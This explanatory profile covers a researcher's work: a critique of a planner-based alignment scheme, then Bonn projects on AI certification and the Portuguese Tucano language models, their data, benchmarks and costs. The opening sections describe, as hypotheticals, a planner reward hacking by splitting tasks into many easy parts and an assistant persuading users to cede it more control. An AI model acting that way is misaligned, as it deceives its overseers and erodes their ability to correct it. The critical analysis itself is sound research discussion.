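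Their proposal uses two AI systems. One works at roughly human level, and people regularly retrain it so that it keeps up with their values. The other, the planner, is more capable than any person. It splits a hard task into parts simple enough for the human-level system to solve and judge. The planner then combines the partial solutions, and a separate program checks whether the complete answer is correct. The planner's reward is the score for correctness plus the sum of the scores for the parts.

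The difficulty is that steps that are harmless individually can produce a bad result together. In the paper's example, an AI agent has to book a restaurant for a group. If it asks each person for their favourite restaurants, finds one that everyone likes, and then books a table, it makes one booking. If it books a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one that suits everybody, it leaves the group with unwanted reservations.

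The scheme therefore depends on what Mai and colleagues call the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis, the idea that a planner rewarded for aligned parts will learn to combine them in an aligned way. They reported no experiments and said the hypothesis needs testing. One test they suggested is to give the planner non-expert feedback on the parts of its plans for tasks in an expert field, and then evaluate how it performs. They also proposed ways to make the hypothesis more likely to hold, such as allowing only simple ways of combining the parts, or having the human-level system judge a summary of the complete plan.

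Every part passes inspection in the restaurant example, which weakens their argument that the planner would find it hard to cheat because every part has to pass. The reward also adds up the scores for the parts, so a planner could earn more by splitting a task into many easy pieces, at least if each piece earns a positive score. This would be reward hacking of the kind Corrêa described in his dissertation. Averaging the scores might avoid this, but they didn't discuss it. They did acknowledge that the scheme doesn't directly address inner alignment.

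The treatment of changing values is the more original part, and it improves on the dissertation by giving developers a definite place to update a system. But it assumes that people's values change first and the system follows. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) questions this order, arguing that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI. If an assistant gradually persuaded its users to let it make more of their decisions, the next round of retraining would record their new preference, and the human-level system would approve plans that give the assistant still more control. To prevent this, developers would need to know how people came to want something as well as what they want.

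## What has he worked on at Bonn since 2024?

Corrêa's postdoctoral work at Bonn began with the certification of AI systems, but his largest project there has been building language models. With three friends from other departments, he has released models for Portuguese, Hindi and Bengali.

### Certified AI

Most of the guidelines that Corrêa reviewed in Porto Alegre were voluntary, and few included a way to check whether developers followed them. At Bonn he joined Certified AI, a project that aims to add that check. It is one of North Rhine-Westphalia's flagship AI projects, and the state's economics ministry paid for Corrêa's post while he worked on his first large Portuguese models, according to *Tucano*, the paper on those models (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2025).

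Philosophers have work to do in such a project because a principle like fairness has to be turned into something an assessor can measure. Suppose a company wants a certificate for a program that shortlists job applicants. An assessor runs it on 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and it shortlists 80 of the men and 70 of the women. Whether the program passes depends on ethical decisions that someone has to make before the testing starts: how large a gap the standard allows, who counts as qualified, and whether equal shortlisting rates are the right measure of fairness.

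A standard is also limited by the quality of its tests. Corrêa ran into this problem when he tried to find out whether his own Portuguese-language models were improving.

### Why build models for Portuguese?

More than 250 million people speak Portuguese, but language models handle it less well than English. In *AI Chatbots for All Languages* (2025), a University of Bonn interview with his team, Corrêa said he had noticed this as a Brazilian and blamed the shortage of good training text. The largest English and Chinese collections had reached about 10 trillion tokens, while almost every Portuguese study before 2024 used fewer than 10 billion.

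Most research groups therefore took an existing model and trained it further on Portuguese. This takes less computing power, but the groups often can't see the original model's training data, so they can't tell how much of the result comes from their own work. Corrêa wanted to know how capable a model could become if it was trained on Portuguese from the start.

Efficiency was another reason. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually break Portuguese words into more pieces than necessary because they were designed for English or for many languages at once. The tokenizer of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, splits a sample of 600,000 Portuguese words into 1,155,951 tokens. One that Corrêa's team later trained splits the same sample into 906,049, or 22% fewer. Models process text token by token, so fewer tokens mean less computation whenever a model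 reads or writes Portuguese.

His first attempt was TeenyTinyLlama, two models with 160 million and 460 million parameters, released in January 2024. He, Nythamar de Oliveira and three people who became his regular collaborators at Bonn trained them on 6.2 billion tokens. Aniket Sen, a physicist, knew how to use large computing clusters. Shiza Fatimah, a computer science student, worked on the datasets, and Sophia Falk, a resource economist, measured the energy use. Corrêa and these three had met through the university's International Club.

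### GigaVerbo and Tucano

The team needed much more text for larger models, so it combined 17 openly available datasets into GigaVerbo, a collection of 145 million documents and about 200 billion tokens. Two collections of web pages supplied 70% of the documents. The rest included blogs, Wikipedia and legal texts. About 4% of the whole collection was machine-translated from English.

The team removed duplicates by computing a short code, called a hash, from each document and deleting any document whose hash had already appeared. This catches only exact copies. Several of the datasets came from overlapping web crawls, so the same article with a different footer could well have survived. For the second version of GigaVerbo, the team switched to a method that also finds near-copies.

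Filtering for quality was harder. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate 110,000 documents from 0 to 1, counted scores of at least 0.8 as high quality and scores up to 0.6 as low, and trained a small Portuguese model to tell the two apart. That model labelled about 50 million documents in the whole collection as low quality, and the team discarded those labelled with more than 95% confidence. In testing, its labels matched GPT-4o's almost perfectly, but the team had left out documents with middling scores, which are the hardest to judge, and nobody compared the labels with human ratings.

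After filtering, about 102 million documents remained, with 129 billion tokens. The often-quoted figure of 200 billion is the size before filtering, so no Tucano model learned from that much distinct text. The largest model was trained on the filtered collection four times, for a total of 515 billion tokens. Earlier research had found that up to about four repetitions work nearly as well as new text.

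The Tucano models have 160 million, 630 million, 1.1 billion and 2.4 billion parameters. The team trained them on the university's Marvin cluster, using eight Nvidia A100 processors for the two smaller models and 16 for the others. Training the largest took 30 days. Corrêa and colleagues reported a total of about 5,900 processor-hours and $5,990, but the running times in the same paper imply about 18,600 processor-hours. At their rate of $1.10 an hour, that would cost about $20,400.

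The team turned the two largest models into chatbots by reusing conversations and preference data from Corrêa's Aira project. In January 2025 it also released ViTucano, a pair of models that can answer questions about images.

The largest Tucano averaged 43.58 on four tests. It beat Google's Gemma-2b (40.38) and GlórIA, a model of European Portuguese (36.05), but scored well below Meta's Llama-3.2-3B (52.00). Llama-3.2-1B, which is about half the size of the largest Tucano, scored 42.95 and beat the 1.1-billion-parameter Tucano (41.55). The University of Bonn (2024) therefore overstated the results when it announced that Tucano outperformed "all multilingual models of comparable size". Even so, Meta had trained Llama-3.2-1B on about 9 trillion tokens, so Tucano's similar scores with 515 billion were a good result.

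### Tests that barely track training

The team started with 14 tests and kept those four. It had saved a copy of each model after every 10.5 billion tokens of training and run all 14 tests on each copy. If a test measures ability, scores should generally rise as training goes on. For each test, the team computed the correlation between score and amount of training, where 1 means the two rise together in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation.

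Only four tests had a correlation above 0.6 for all four model sizes. In two of them the model has to predict the last word of a passage, in another it has to choose the most plausible ending to a text, and the fourth is ARC, the set of school science questions that Corrêa had used for Aira. On the Brazilian bar exam the correlations were between 0.21 and 0.34, although GigaVerbo contained billions of tokens of legal text. On HateBR, a test of recognising hateful comments, the largest model's correlation was −0.36, which means its score tended to fall with training.

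This weakens many published comparisons. A model that scores 52 on a test, then 47 after further training, beats a rival that scores 50 only if its developers stop at the earlier point. The choice of test also matters. The TeenyTinyLlama team has described its larger model as better than Bloom-1b7, a multilingual model, but on the four tests the team came to trust, Bloom scored 40.37 and TeenyTinyLlama 33.78.

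Choosing tests this way is risky because a team that keeps only the tests on which its models improve will tend to look good. Some larger Portuguese models built on Llama did much better than Tucano on the tests that the team set aside. In the *Tucano* preprint, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2024) suspected that these models had been overfitted to the style of the questions, but a simpler explanation was that the larger models had learned more.

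The team's later work mostly supports the simpler explanation, at least for exams. In the Tucano 2 paper, Corrêa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters and far more training. Its scores on the bar exam and two sets of university entrance questions rose steadily, but clear progress took more than 660 billion tokens. The first Tucano models had stopped training too early to show it. Scores on HateBR and several other tests remained erratic even for SmolLM3, so the original warning still applies to those tests.

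The team now uses two sets of tests, one easy and one hard. The easy set shows progress early in training, and the hard set contains the exams and other tests of knowledge and reading. The team adjusts scores so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect result. For example, 37% on a test with four options becomes 16, because guessing would give 25% and the model covered 12 of the remaining 75 points.

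### Polyglot and the two kinds of Tucano 2

Corrêa and Sen's Polyglot project extended this work to other languages. On 5 March 2026 it released Tucano 2 together with LilMoo, a Hindi model, and LilTii, a Bengali model with 0.6 billion parameters. Both Hindi and Bengali are very widely spoken, but by October 2025 the team had found only 80 billion tokens of Hindi and 20 billion of Bengali. Sen explained in the interview with the University of Bonn that people often mix these languages with English online and that Indian academics often write directly in English.

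For Tucano 2, the team rebuilt GigaVerbo with about 320 billion tokens. They used an AI model to rate 700,000 documents for educational value and toxicity, then trained smaller models on those ratings to rate the rest. They also used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to generate 9.3 billion tokens of text on subjects that were scarce on the web.

To test how much the selection mattered, the team trained four identical models on different parts of the data, with 46 billion tokens each. The model trained on educational and generated text scored 34.4% on the science questions, while the one trained on the less educational web pages scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing.

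Only one Tucano 2 model, *Tucano2-0.6B-Base*, was trained from scratch. Polygl0t's information page for the model and the paper both give 195,000 training steps of 2,097,152 tokens each, or about 409 billion tokens in total. The paper's figures for the three stages of training add up to 506 billion, so at least one of them is wrong. The most likely error is the first stage's figure of 292 billion, because 100,000 steps of that size come to 210 billion. About 63% of the training text was Portuguese, and most of the rest was English.

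The other models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3.7 billion parameters, began as Qwen3 models that Alibaba had trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. The team replaced Qwen's vocabulary of 151,000 tokens with its own of 49,000. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the team built a list for each new token by combining the lists of tokens that both vocabularies shared. It then trained the models on another 50 to 100 billion tokens, all in Portuguese.

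The table compares the results with the Qwen models, using the adjusted scores from the Tucano 2 paper.

| Model | Origin | Easy set | Hard set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucano2-0.6B | From scratch | 40.28 | 0.99 | 20.64 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Alibaba | 26.41 | 32.38 | 29.40 |
| Tucano2-qwen-0.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 39.93 | 30.79 | 35.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Alibaba | 40.94 | 48.03 | 44.48 |
| Tucano2-qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.97 | 47.82 | 47.90 |
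| Qwen3-4B | Alibaba | 52.52 | 63.20 | 57.86 |
| Tucano2-qwen-3.7B | Qwen3-4B | 57.41 | 61.00 | 59.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 54.12 | 61.83 | 57.97 |

The model trained from scratch writes Portuguese well for its size but does no better than guessing on the exams. The adapted models do well on both the easy and hard test sets, but their exam knowledge came from Alibaba's original models. At all three sizes, the extra Portuguese training raised scores on the easy set and slightly lowered them on the hard set.

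The generated text also included many multiple-choice questions, because the team knew that training on them can raise scores on tests in the same format. The team removed questions that overlapped with the tests, but the practice is still close to what Corrêa and his colleagues had suspected other developers of doing. The questions can't have helped very much by themselves, since the model trained from scratch was given the same kind and still failed the exams.

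### Do they beat much larger systems?

The University of Bonn wrote in *Researchers develop a ChatGPT for Portuguese* (2026) that the Tucano 2 models "outperform much larger multilingual systems". This is partly true. The largest Tucano 2 has a higher average score than Qwen2.5-7B, which has nearly twice as many parameters, and the middle one beats Llama-3.2-3B by more than seven points. But the lead over Qwen2.5-7B is only 1.24 points, and Qwen2.5-7B is still ahead on the hard set. The paper doesn't compare Tucano 2 with the far larger systems behind commercial chatbots, so "ChatGPT" in the headline describes the kind of product rather than its quality.

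The chatbot versions do worse. The largest scored 53.64 overall, ahead of Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen3-4B at 51.36. The overall score averages seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, one of following instructions and one of writing code. Tucano leads on knowledge and reasoning (56.22 to 42.33) but is far behind on instructions (41.67 to 79.33) and code (47.56 to 86.59). If the three abilities counted equally, Qwen would lead by about 69 to 48. A Brazilian might prefer Tucano for help with an exam question, but probably not for writing a letter in a particular format.

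Unusually, Tucano 2's second set of chatbots works through problems step by step in Portuguese before answering. When the team tried to get Qwen3 and SmolLM3 to do the same, those models often switched to English. A Portuguese speaker can therefore follow the reasoning Tucano 2 presents, though it may not show how the model actually reached its answer.

### What €10,000 doesn't cover

The university also says that Polyglot had a budget of "just €10,000" and has published 28 models and more than 20 datasets. The budget figure understates what the project cost. It can't include the researchers' salaries. When they published the first Tucano, the state ministry was paying Corrêa and the German Research Foundation was paying Sen. It also leaves out most of the computing, which the team did on the university's cluster.

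Generating the artificial text alone took about 48,000 processor-hours. Even at 25 US cents an hour, far below the rate the team had used for its A100 processors, that would cost $12,000. This step used 14,400 of the roughly 20,700 kilowatt-hours that the team recorded for Tucano 2, a total that excludes cooling and much of the data processing.

The largest omission is Alibaba's original training of Qwen3. The team estimates that the extra Portuguese training of the 3.7-billion-parameter model took about 0.13% as much computing. This is a good argument for adapting existing models, since a small group can get a useful result for very little money, but it doesn't mean that a university could build such a model from scratch for €10,000.

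### Openness and sovereignty

Corrêa favors open models partly because, when developers publish only the finished model, other researchers can't check the result and have to repeat the same expensive experiments. He and his colleagues released the data, code, training logs and 111 intermediate versions of the first Tucano models. "There is no secret source we are hiding", he told the University of Bonn. Falk added that selling the models would go against the team's values.

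In 2024 Corrêa and colleagues also made a political case for building new models over adapting old ones. In the preprint of the first Tucano paper, they asked whether speakers of low-resource languages should forever "wait and recycle" what others had developed behind closed doors. If so, they argued, many of these speakers would be living under a form of "technological colonialism", the control of a technology by a few companies or regions. They concluded that anyone who wanted technological sovereignty should support building new models. This extends Corrêa's earlier complaint that rich countries were writing the rules for AI.

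The passage is missing from the version that *Patterns* published in 2025. By March 2026 the team had written, in Hugging Face's *Building Tucano 2* (2026), that its work "is not about 'sovereignty'" but about openness and collaboration. The team gave no reason for the change, but the 2024 argument would have been awkward to repeat, because the best Tucano 2 models adapt a Chinese company's models, an approach the preprint had warned against relying on.

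Relying on Qwen3 also makes the team's work less open. Anyone can repeat the team's own training, but not Alibaba's earlier training of Qwen3, because Alibaba didn't release everything needed to reproduce it. The model the team trained from scratch is more open, though some of its training text was also generated by Qwen models. For now, a Portuguese model of this size cannot be both independent and good at exams. Much more computing power and text might change that, and Corrêa said in October 2025 that the team had applied to the German Research Foundation for long-term funding.

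### Who uses the models?

According to Polyglot's project page, the German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle covered GigaVerbo on 29 November 2024 and called it the largest Portuguese database for AI in the headline. The page also lists a version of Tucano that an outside developer adapted for Intel's software.

The clearest case of outside use is a model for Brazil's labour courts. In *Uirapuru-JT (Tucano 2)*, Oliveira and Nascimento describe training a Tucano model further on a large collection of court decisions. They call the original model Tucano 2, but its 2.4 billion parameters and vocabulary of 32,000 tokens match the largest model of the first generation. Corrêa had hoped for this sort of reuse, which was possible because he had released the model under a permissive licence.

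From 10 to 13 March 2026, the team also held a workshop in Bonn to teach its methods to people who wanted to build language technology for their own communities. In July 2026, the newest release on Polyglot's page was still the one from 5 March.
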